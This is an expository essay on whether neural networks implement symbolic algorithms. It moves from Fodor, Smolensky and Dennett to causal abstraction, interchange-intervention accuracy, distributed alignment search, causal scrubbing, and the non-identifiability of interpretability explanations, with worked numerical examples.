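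The comparison with physics does not settle whether the symbols are real. If quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is strictly speaking false, but Ramsey and colleagues grant that one could plausibly say the new theory kept the old one's objects. They think beliefs are more like caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be, and that nothing in the new theory of the mind corresponds to them.

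### Symbols that a network implements

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the mind does operate on symbols. Their main evidence is systematicity, which means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. An inner code with such parts and rules for combining them is called a language of thought.

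A neural network might still implement a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that connectionists accept that one can build a symbol-processing computer out of simple units. Showing that neurons form a network would therefore not settle how the mind represents the world, because the states that do the representing might still be symbols. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma in which a connectionist theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but offers no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

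Smolensky agrees that his programme would be defeated if networks merely implemented symbolic programs, because a symbolic program would then give an exact and complete account of behaviour, which his hypothesis denies. He also considers it irrelevant that networks and ordinary computers can simulate each other. A program that simulates his networks contains symbols, but they stand for activations and weights, not for things like coffee or cups.

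Fodor and Pylyshyn think this difference matters less. They read Smolensky's units as still representing things, only divided more finely, as symbolic theorists had long done with the features of speech sounds and word meanings. Chater and Oaksford (1990) reply in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had repeatedly tried to give networks structured representations, so structure cannot be what separates them from symbolic theorists.

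### A sentence as a sum of products

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, Smolensky tried to meet the challenge with models that were supposed to do without classical symbols. In a small example of his tensor-product representations, John is the vector (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Recording who loves whom also requires vectors for the roles, say (1, 0) for the agent, who does the loving, and (0, 1) for the patient, who is loved.

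The outer product of two vectors is a table of each number in the first multiplied by each number in the second. John as agent gives a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Mary as patient gives one with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum, with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), represents "John loves Mary". The table with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) represents "Mary loves John".

Taking the dot product of each row with the agent vector gives the vector for the agent. For "John loves Mary", the result is (1, 0), which is exactly John. The patient vector recovers Mary exactly in the same way. This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the roles would overlap.

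| Patient vector | Rows for "John loves Mary" | Readout vector for the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0): John |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6): John plus 0.6 of Mary |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0): John |

The corrected readout vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector, so it removes Mary completely. Such a vector exists whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

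With three roles in two dimensions, that condition fails. If the recipient of a gift has the vector (0, 1), the patient vector is 0.6 times the agent vector plus 0.8 times the recipient vector. Adding any vector d to the patient's filler while subtracting 0.6d from the agent's and 0.8d from the recipient's leaves the sum unchanged, so the table no longer determines who or what fills each role. The readout vector (1, −0.75) now returns the agent's filler minus 0.75 times the recipient's. One can still recover the fillers if they come from a short list. With only John and Mary, for example, the eight possible combinations produce eight different tables. But this requires searching the known combinations, not just computing a weighted sum.

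A distributed state can have an exact symbolic description. If we re-encode John as (0.6, 0.8) and Mary as (−0.8, 0.6) and keep the original roles, no single number stands for either of them, but both readouts remain exact. Exactness depends on how many roles there are and how their vectors are arranged. Language models probably often represent more features than their activations have dimensions, since the dimensions number in the thousands and researchers label features by the million.

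The same arithmetic works for facts stored in weights, and it exposes a gap in the argument against beliefs. Let the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) stand for Dallas and Oakland, and the outputs (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) for Texas and California. Adding the outer products of each output with its input gives a weight table with the rows (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). Both answers use all four weights. Subtracting the product for Oakland changes all four, to (0.48, 0.64) and (0.36, 0.48), after which Oakland returns (0, 0) and Dallas still returns exactly Texas. This removes one fact and leaves the other intact, just as Henry forgot one fact and nothing else. So facts may be separable even if every weight helps store every fact. The example doesn't settle whether the facts in Network A are separable, because that network has only four hidden units and its steps are not linear.

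An exact readout also doesn't show what a network will do next. Suppose a later layer uses the simple readout (1, 0.6) for John and Mary. "The agent is John" predicts the layer's behaviour correctly if it picks the largest number, but misleads if it accepts everything above 0.5, because it will then treat both John and Mary as agents. Smolensky notes that in a purely linear network, the laws for whole patterns have the same form as the laws for units, but most interesting networks are not purely linear.

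Fodor and Pylyshyn could argue that the exact case implements symbols. Swapping the columns of the original table turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" and works for any pair of fillers, so the system is systematic in this respect. A defender of Smolensky can answer that the state does not literally contain John the way the sentence contains the word. Some philosophers reply that a language of thought never required its parts to be side by side. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as implementation, and later work offers formal criteria for this.

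### When a compressed description is true

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to think about useful descriptions that have exceptions. He printed six frames of 900 dots from the same recipe, ten rows in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black bars. He added different amounts of random noise to the frames. One can transmit any frame dot by dot in 900 bits, or as the recipe with a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has found it.

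With 1 percent noise, nine dots break the pattern. Ten bits are enough to give a dot's position, so listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits, plus a few for the recipe. With 25 percent noise, listing 225 positions would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to record every dot directly. But a code designed for this amount of noise needs only about 730 bits on average, so the bars are still real by Dennett's standard. At 50 percent noise, no code saves any bits on average. A description can also leave out the exceptions and report only "bars with 25 percent noise", which is often all anyone wants to know.

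Dennett defends what he calls mild realism about beliefs. He argues that describing people as believers captures a real pattern because it lets us predict what they will do. He finds that pattern in their behaviour, while Fodor looks for it in structures in the brain.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends heavily on where the pattern is. A description in terms of beliefs could capture a real pattern in a model's answers without showing how the model produces them, like the wrong pairing for the four-input circuit. To use Dennett's standard for the steps, one would have to apply it to the intermediate states. The description should then include the readout vectors and the exceptions, since otherwise one could hide most of the information in the readout. Even a description that compresses the states well would still need to be tested by intervention, for the same reason that a probe does.

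### Logging what a system believes and wants

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. His central challenge is to build a thought-logging system, which would take the algorithmic facts about an AI system, and perhaps facts about its environment, and list the AI system's attitudes over time. The log might include "believes that Dallas is in Texas". Reason logging would add the reasons for an attitude, and mechanism logging would add the internal mechanisms responsible for it where possible. Chalmers expects reasons to be more helpful to ordinary readers and mechanisms to scientists.

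He grants that this research programme is highly non-trivial. He notes that even for people, thought logging is piecemeal and limited, based largely on behaviour and occasionally on known correlations between brain states and attitudes. There is therefore no complete human log to imitate or to check a method against. He is also open to a class of attitudes broader than the familiar ones, which seems wise, because a system might have states that function like beliefs in some ways but not others. If the log depends on facts about the environment, the activations and weights alone may not determine what a state is about.

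The older arguments show where such a log would be hardest to write. A list of everything a system believes at one moment would have to include beliefs it is not currently using, so it would have to draw on the weights. A log of reasons would have to answer the Clouseau question of which beliefs actually led to a conclusion. In the Dallas case, the entry "because Dallas is in Texas" could be correct and still omit the more direct path to "Austin".

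Degrees would also be difficult to record. For the state (1, 0.6), the log could record that John is the agent, or that John is the agent and Mary is too, to a lesser extent. Choosing between these entries would require knowing whether anything later in the network responds to the 0.6.

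## Matching an algorithm to a network by intervention

Causal abstraction defines faithfulness through interventions, which can show whether later layers respond to a value inside a network. A researcher writes an algorithm, specifies which activations represent which of its variables, and makes matching interventions on the algorithm and the network. If the effects always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

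### The condition

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. The four-input circuit that compares input 1 with input 2 and input 3 with input 4 is a causal model with seven variables: four inputs, two comparisons and an output. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every number it computes. Running a causal model means computing all the values in order, starting from the inputs.

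An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant. For example, if we hold the circuit's second comparison at 1, it no longer depends on inputs 3 and 4, but the output still depends on the comparison as before. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a source input, records the chosen variable's value, and holds the variable at that value in a run on a base input.

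The algorithm and the network have different variables, so comparing them requires two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network (the low-level model), H is the algorithm (the high-level model), and L_i is the network after intervention i. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. Both sides must give the same state for every intervention that ω covers. Choosing an input counts as an intervention because it fixes the input variables, so the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary inputs.

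In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of numbers in the network, the groups do not overlap, and τ ignores any number outside them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) construct τ for the intermediate groups by running the same input through the network and the algorithm, then pairing each group's numbers with its variable's value. If two inputs produce the same numbers in a group but different values of its variable, the proposed correspondence fails.

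### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the condition with a network of 13 numbers that the four-input circuit describes. It has four inputs x, four numbers h in the first hidden layer, four numbers g in the second, and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄

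y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is a, the size of the difference between inputs 1 and 2, and h₃ + h₄ is b, the size of the difference between inputs 3 and 4. The output y is then max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). If the minus signs in front of 0.99 were plus signs, y would be positive whenever either pair was unequal, so the network would give the wrong answer when both were.

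In the translation, the inputs keep their values. "Input 1 equals input 2" is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and "input 3 equals input 4" is 1 if h₃ = h₄ and 0 otherwise. The circuit's output is 1 if y ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The four numbers g have no counterpart in the circuit.

| Run | First hidden layer | y | Read as | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
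| Input (1, 1, 0, 1), with h₃ and h₄ from a run on (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (5, 0, 0.01, 0) | (5, 0, 0.01, 0) | about 0.03 | 0 | 1 |

The first run contains one equal and one unequal pair, so the circuit's output is 0. The second run uses the same input with an interchange intervention. Inputs 3 and 4 are equal in the source (0, 0, 1, 1), so according to the circuit, inserting their comparison should change the output to 1. The network's output changes to 1 as predicted.

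In the last run, the circuit and the network disagree. Both pairs are unequal, so the two comparisons agree and the circuit outputs 1, but the network's output reads as 0. If a is the larger difference and b the smaller, y is positive exactly when 0.01a is greater than 1.99b. The network therefore goes wrong on two unequal pairs whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. This never happens with inputs of 0 and 1, because two unequal pairs then both have a difference of 1. The circuit therefore describes the network exactly on binary inputs but incorrectly on some others, although the weights are the same.

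### Scoring the match

Networks that people train for practical tasks rarely meet the condition exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output, once translated, is the one the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps tested

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs. Swaps between different inputs provide the information about internal steps.

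Interchange interventions can distinguish the two pairings of the four-input circuit, which comparing outputs alone cannot do. There are 256 ways to choose a base and a source from the 16 binary inputs. If we replace the base's values of h₁ and h₂ with the source's each time, the correct pairing predicts all 256 outputs. The wrong pairing, which takes h₁ and h₂ to stand for "input 1 equals input 3" and h₃ and h₄ for "input 2 equals input 4", predicts only 128. Its interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 50 percent, no better than guessing, even though its fidelity is 100 percent.

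The wrong pairing would still fail if we chose different numbers in the first hidden layer. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set the whole layer to zero, so swapping any part of it between them changes nothing. Under the wrong pairing, however, "input 1 equals input 3" is false for the first input and true for the second, and swapping that value alone should change the output.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is a weaker requirement than the causal abstraction formula, which compares whole states. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the algorithm's output after the intervention and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Testing each variable separately partly makes up for this, since a variable in the wrong place will usually produce some wrong outputs.

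The number of possible swaps also grows quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues hand-built a larger network that compares shapes, with three possible shapes in each of four places. It has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. They could check that network exhaustively, but researchers can only test a sample of the swaps in a language model. Even if 200 out of 200 random swaps succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops statistical guarantees for such scores that are meant to stay valid when researchers choose further tests as they go.

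### Finding variables spread over many neurons

The 13-number network keeps each comparison in its own pair of numbers because its designers chose the weights. Trained networks usually spread variables over overlapping sets of neurons, so swapping neurons can give a misleadingly low score. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees. Its output is the sum of the two hidden numbers minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true".

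The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. On (0, 1), its hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, or false. Suppose we want to replace p with its value from the input (1, 1), which should make the answer true. The hidden numbers for (1, 1) are 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy over only the first, we get (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is still false, because the network encodes p along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron. If we instead undo the rotation for both inputs, copy over the first coordinate and rotate back, we get (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is true.

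Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from data:

1. Choose an algorithm, a variable in it, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations with a matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the output that the algorithm predicts for this swap.

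Training changes only R, not the network's weights or the algorithm, so a good score has to come from structure already in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network.

In their main experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a version of the four-input task with objects in place of bits. Each object was a random vector, and the networks were perfectly accurate on objects that had not appeared in training. The researchers then tested three proposals about what the networks compute on the way to the answer. The table gives the best accuracy for the first hidden layer and the best result from a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

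| Proposed intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A researcher who looked only at groups of neurons would probably have concluded that these networks do not compare the pairs. However, the figures for the learned rotations are the best of three attempts and come from the data used to train the rotations. They show that a suitable rotation exists for those swaps, but not how well it would work for new ones.

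As a control, the researchers applied the search to untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer has many directions to choose from. Even a rotation can therefore fit accidental structure, and unrestricted alignment maps make this problem much worse.

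In a second experiment, an incorrect description received a perfect score. The language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". The proposed algorithm works out whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9 of 12, the search found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00, which suggests that the layer stores the relation between the words.

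The researchers then looked for a part of this supposed relation that stood for one of the words alone, and found one with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The layer seems to hold the two words side by side, and later layers compute the relation between them. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation, so the original test could not distinguish the two cases. In the networks that compared objects, the same check scored only about 0.51, which is good evidence that those networks had computed equality itself.

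### Language models

For large language models, the main practical difficulty was choosing k, the size of the swapped part, because trying every size at every layer takes a lot of computing. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made k learnable along with the rotation and used the method on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied distributed alignment search to pronoun choice, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied it to cyclic concepts in Llama.

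The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in column arithmetic, using pairs of four-digit problems in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, swapping the learned component produced the exact predicted answer in only 1.6 percent of cases for a model after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5 percent for the same model after full post-training.

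The search failed to find a carry even on the problems used to select the intervention, where the scores were about as low (3.1 and 9.4 percent), so poor generalisation does not explain the result. The models might still have a carry but spread it over several layers or token positions, or store it in a form that no rotation separates. A low score is evidence against the combination of the algorithm, the proposed location and the type of alignment map, but does not show which of them is wrong.

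### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions leave most of the network alone, so if an explanation omits an important part of the process, that part keeps working during the test and may help produce the predicted output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by replacing everything that could be replaced without harm if the explanation were right. The network should then still perform well if the explanation is right.

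Suppose that, according to an explanation, one component of a network checks only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), one should be able to replace that component's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Activations that are irrelevant under the explanation can be replaced with activations from any input. Causal scrubbing makes these replacements at random, working back from the output to the input, so one answer may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

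Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The proposed algorithm makes two checks. The first is whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the second is whether any closing parenthesis lacks a partner. The explanation assigned these checks to three attention heads, units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and described how the heads get their information.

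The score compares the network's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, before and after scrubbing. The normal loss counts as 100 percent, and the loss with randomly shuffled labels counts as 0 percent.

| What the explanation specifies | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The three heads, and how the first check gets its information | 88% |
| The three heads, and how the second check gets its information | 84% |
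| All of the above | 72% |

More specific explanations allow more replacements, so the most detailed one unsurprisingly scored lowest. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate. That may be generous, because the scale makes 72 percent look better than it is. About 26 percent of the sequences were balanced, and a program that gave every sequence a 26 percent probability of being balanced would have scored above 80 percent. However, the network is extremely confident, so each mistake after scrubbing adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed network may therefore have kept more information about the right answer than its score reflects.

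The method was more useful for improving an explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen "AB" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35 percent of performance. Allowing for several further routes, such as comparing three consecutive tokens rather than just one, raised the figure to 86 percent.

One of the researchers later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. He suspects that one reason few others adopted causal scrubbing is that it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including one for modular arithmetic. Both could be right, since an explanation that accounts for nearly everything is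 much easier to find in a toy model.

### What a passing score leaves open

A high interchange-intervention accuracy is evidence that, on inputs like those tested, changing this part of the activation changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This is considerably more than fidelity can show. But the algorithm may not include all the variables the network uses. For the 13-number network, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is "input 1 equals input 2", and which does everything else in a single step, would also score 100 percent. The score of 0.99 for "whether the first pair is equal" in the trained networks is another example of a high score that does not show the algorithm is complete.

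When a missing variable does lower the score, researchers cannot identify the cause from the score alone. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens and each is true half the time. They deliberately proposed an algorithm with no intermediate steps, whose only variable was the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a place in layer 7 where swapping the supposed answer had the predicted effect in about 78 percent of cases.

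Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs into two groups within which swaps nearly always worked. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the final answer was the same as C. In the other, "A and B" was always true. They concluded that the layer held C at that place, not the answer. Arithmetic supports this. If a swap transfers only C, it gives a wrong result when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the base and the source. This happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8, so the expected accuracy is about 81 percent, close to what they found. They then added the missing variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full structure of the computation.

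Averages can also hide inputs on which an explanation fails. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. They tested the explanation that the model first finds the relevant statement's position in the list, then retrieves the name from that position. Across all inputs, swapping activations between two inputs gave the predicted result in both directions for only 24 percent of pairs. But the explanation worked well for the first three positions and the last, and poorly for the six in between. For the positions where it worked, a rule based on position alone picked out inputs with 90 percent accuracy.

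Restricting the inputs can also make a test too easy. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. Accuracy on new cases was 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping this part of the activations between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a part that had nothing to do with language would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the part they found does not represent language in general, and the high scores within a language do little to show that it represents anything about language.

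A score also applies only to the kinds of input the researcher tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a search trained on a narrow set of inputs may find a variable that exists only for those inputs, and that more powerful searches make this more likely. They also cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict behaviour on altered tasks, such as judging prices in Turkish lira after the search used another currency. Testing a few such changes seems more useful than adding thousands of swaps of the original kind.

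The tests also cover a limited set of internal states. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that interchange interventions check the general condition only for values that inputs produce. A swap can still combine values that never occur together, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines how interventions can move a network into unnatural states. Swaps of whole comparisons in the 13-number network avoid this problem because each combination of the first pair's values with the second pair's occurs for some input. In a language model, nobody can check all the combinations, so an unexpected output after a swap may result from a wrong algorithm or an unnatural state.

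Finally, translating activations into variables often replaces quantities with categories. The 13-number network records how far apart the inputs in each pair are, but the circuit's variables record only whether they differ, so differences of 0.01 and 5 both become "unequal". This loses nothing when all inputs are 0 or 1, but on (5, 0, 0.01, 0) the network's output depends on the sizes of the differences, which the circuit can't represent.

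Counting correct outputs also hides the size of an effect, because a barely sufficient change counts the same as a large one. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead measures how much a swap raises the probability of the source's answer relative to the base's. Causal scrubbing can hardly test a continuous quantity, because it allows a replacement only if the two inputs have exactly the same value for the variable. Redwood Research experimented with a more general version that allows approximate matches, but reported that some conceptual problems remained, including how to combine two explanations into one.

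## How much freedom the translation between formats may have

An alignment map transforms a network's activations so that a researcher can match parts of them to an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. A more flexible map can match a network to more algorithms, and a flexible enough map may match it to one unrelated to how the network works. Philosophers discussed an extreme version of this problem long before anyone trained alignment maps.

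### Rocks and walls as computers

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B, while a rock slowly warming in the sun passes through the physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4 without repeating any. If A stands for "r1 or r3" and B for "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the moving molecules of the wall behind him has the same structure as the word processor WordStar.

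Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a computation also specifies what would have happened in other circumstances, whereas Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through. But he found that this requirement alone rules out little. Suppose a system contains a clock that never repeats a state and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Together, the two readings show where the system started and how long it has been running. That is enough to determine the state of any automaton that takes no inputs, so a mapping can assign the right state to every possible pair of readings.

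Chalmers therefore also required structured states, a condition that a rock would almost certainly not meet. If the automaton has several memory cells, each must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another according to the automaton's rules, even for combinations of states that never occur.

Causal abstraction has similar requirements, since it divides an algorithm into separate variables and tests them by intervention. But a variable spread over many neurons has no dedicated part of the network, and it has its own coordinates only after the alignment map re-describes the layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much freedom this re-description allows.

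### A map that does the computing

The four-input circuit is a convenient example. Suppose we add a layer before the 13-number network, and this layer only copies the inputs x₁ to x₄, which are all 0 or 1. We then re-describe the layer with four new numbers: whether x₁ equals x₃, x₁ itself, whether x₂ equals x₄, and x₂ itself. This loses no information, because x₁ and the first comparison determine x₃, and x₂ and the second comparison determine x₄. Now we replace the first comparison with its value from another input.

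| State of the copying layer | x₁ to x₄ | x₁ = x₃? | x₁ | x₂ = x₄? | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the swap | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the swap the two comparisons differ, so the wrong pairing predicts an output of 0. The network receives 1, 1, 1, 0 and does output 0. The prediction is correct for all 256 combinations of base and source, because every swap produces four zeros and ones, for which both pairings give the same answer. The wrong pairing thus has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent, even though the next layer compares input 1 with input 2. The layer being tested compares nothing, so the comparison in the wrong pairing comes from the alignment map.

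Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. If there is no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions, at least for interventions that insert values from other runs:

- One could list the possible inputs, as one could list all texts or all digital images of a given size.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
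- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map in two parts. The first part covers activations that occur without an intervention at the layer in question. Each activation identifies the run it came from, so the map can re-describe it so that every coordinate also identifies the run. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable of the algorithm, because one can look up the variable's value for that run. The second part covers the new combinations that swaps create. Each combination contains enough information to work out the algorithm's output, so the inverse of the map can send it to an unused activation that makes the network produce that output. There are always enough of these activations. The network then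 gives the predicted answer, although the map, rather than the network, has run the algorithm.

The second condition is the modern counterpart of Chalmers's clock and dial, where a system whose state always preserves its past can be interpreted as performing almost any computation. The first hidden layer of the 13-number network doesn't meet this condition. It has the same values for some inputs that the wrong pairing distinguishes, so no map, however complex, can make that pairing succeed at that layer. Unfortunately, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct if one ignores rounding, and they found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested.

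### Results in trained and random networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They compared maps that assign variables to individual neurons, linear maps (in effect rotations), and reversible neural networks whose size they could vary.

The main task was the version of the four-input problem with objects in place of bits. The trained networks were more than 99 percent accurate. With linear maps, the score for "whether each pair is equal" fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. With the flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the comparison appeared to happen depended on the choice of map. In networks with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80 percent in the first layer in the best of five attempts.

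The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, to pick the answer. The researchers tested it on the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps scored 100 percent in random networks of every size.

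One check rules out random networks with such a score. An alignment map is reversible, so swapping part of an input's state with itself leaves the activation unchanged, and the random network gives its usual wrong answer. The formal definition of causal abstraction covers ordinary runs as well as swaps, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of this network, whatever the score. Networks that do solve the task are a more serious problem, because they pass this check and, by the theorem, every algorithm for the task fits them.

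In practice, flexible maps did not fit every proposal that Sutter and colleagues tested. The proposal that the networks copy the first object and do everything else in one step scored about 50 percent with all three kinds of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small, since the layers seem to contain the first object's identity. If so, the theorem is right about what is possible, but a researcher is less likely to be misled by accident than it suggests.

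In the 410-million-parameter model, less flexible maps worked better as training progressed. The model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that training puts the relevant variable into a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours a linear encoding, but say they cannot justify it formally.

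### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can fit a network even when the range of allowed explanations is modest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of very small networks. They found that several algorithms could match one network and that one algorithm could match several places in it. Even when they kept only the smallest faithful circuits, many incompatible ones remained.

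*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The analysis produced these results because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks have a deeper problem called non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data may not single out one answer.

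Whether it does depends on which questions we ask of the network, which explanations we allow, and how we measure error. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits made of one or both nodes, and the usual test sets every node outside the circuit to 0. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass, because either node can produce the right output by itself.

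A preference for small circuits excludes only the last of these, the complete description. It does not distinguish between the other two, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Asking further questions helps to distinguish them. The table shows the output for X = 0 after an intervention.

| | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit "A alone" | 1 | 0 |
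| Circuit "B alone" | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit "A and B" | 1 | 1 |

These are in effect interchange interventions, since A has the value 1 on the input X = 1, so they are a better test than removing everything outside a circuit. If some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of candidates that remain. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. When several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, which here means saying that either node is sufficient. This seems better than reporting whichever circuit a search happened to find, though for a language model the full set may be far too large to list.

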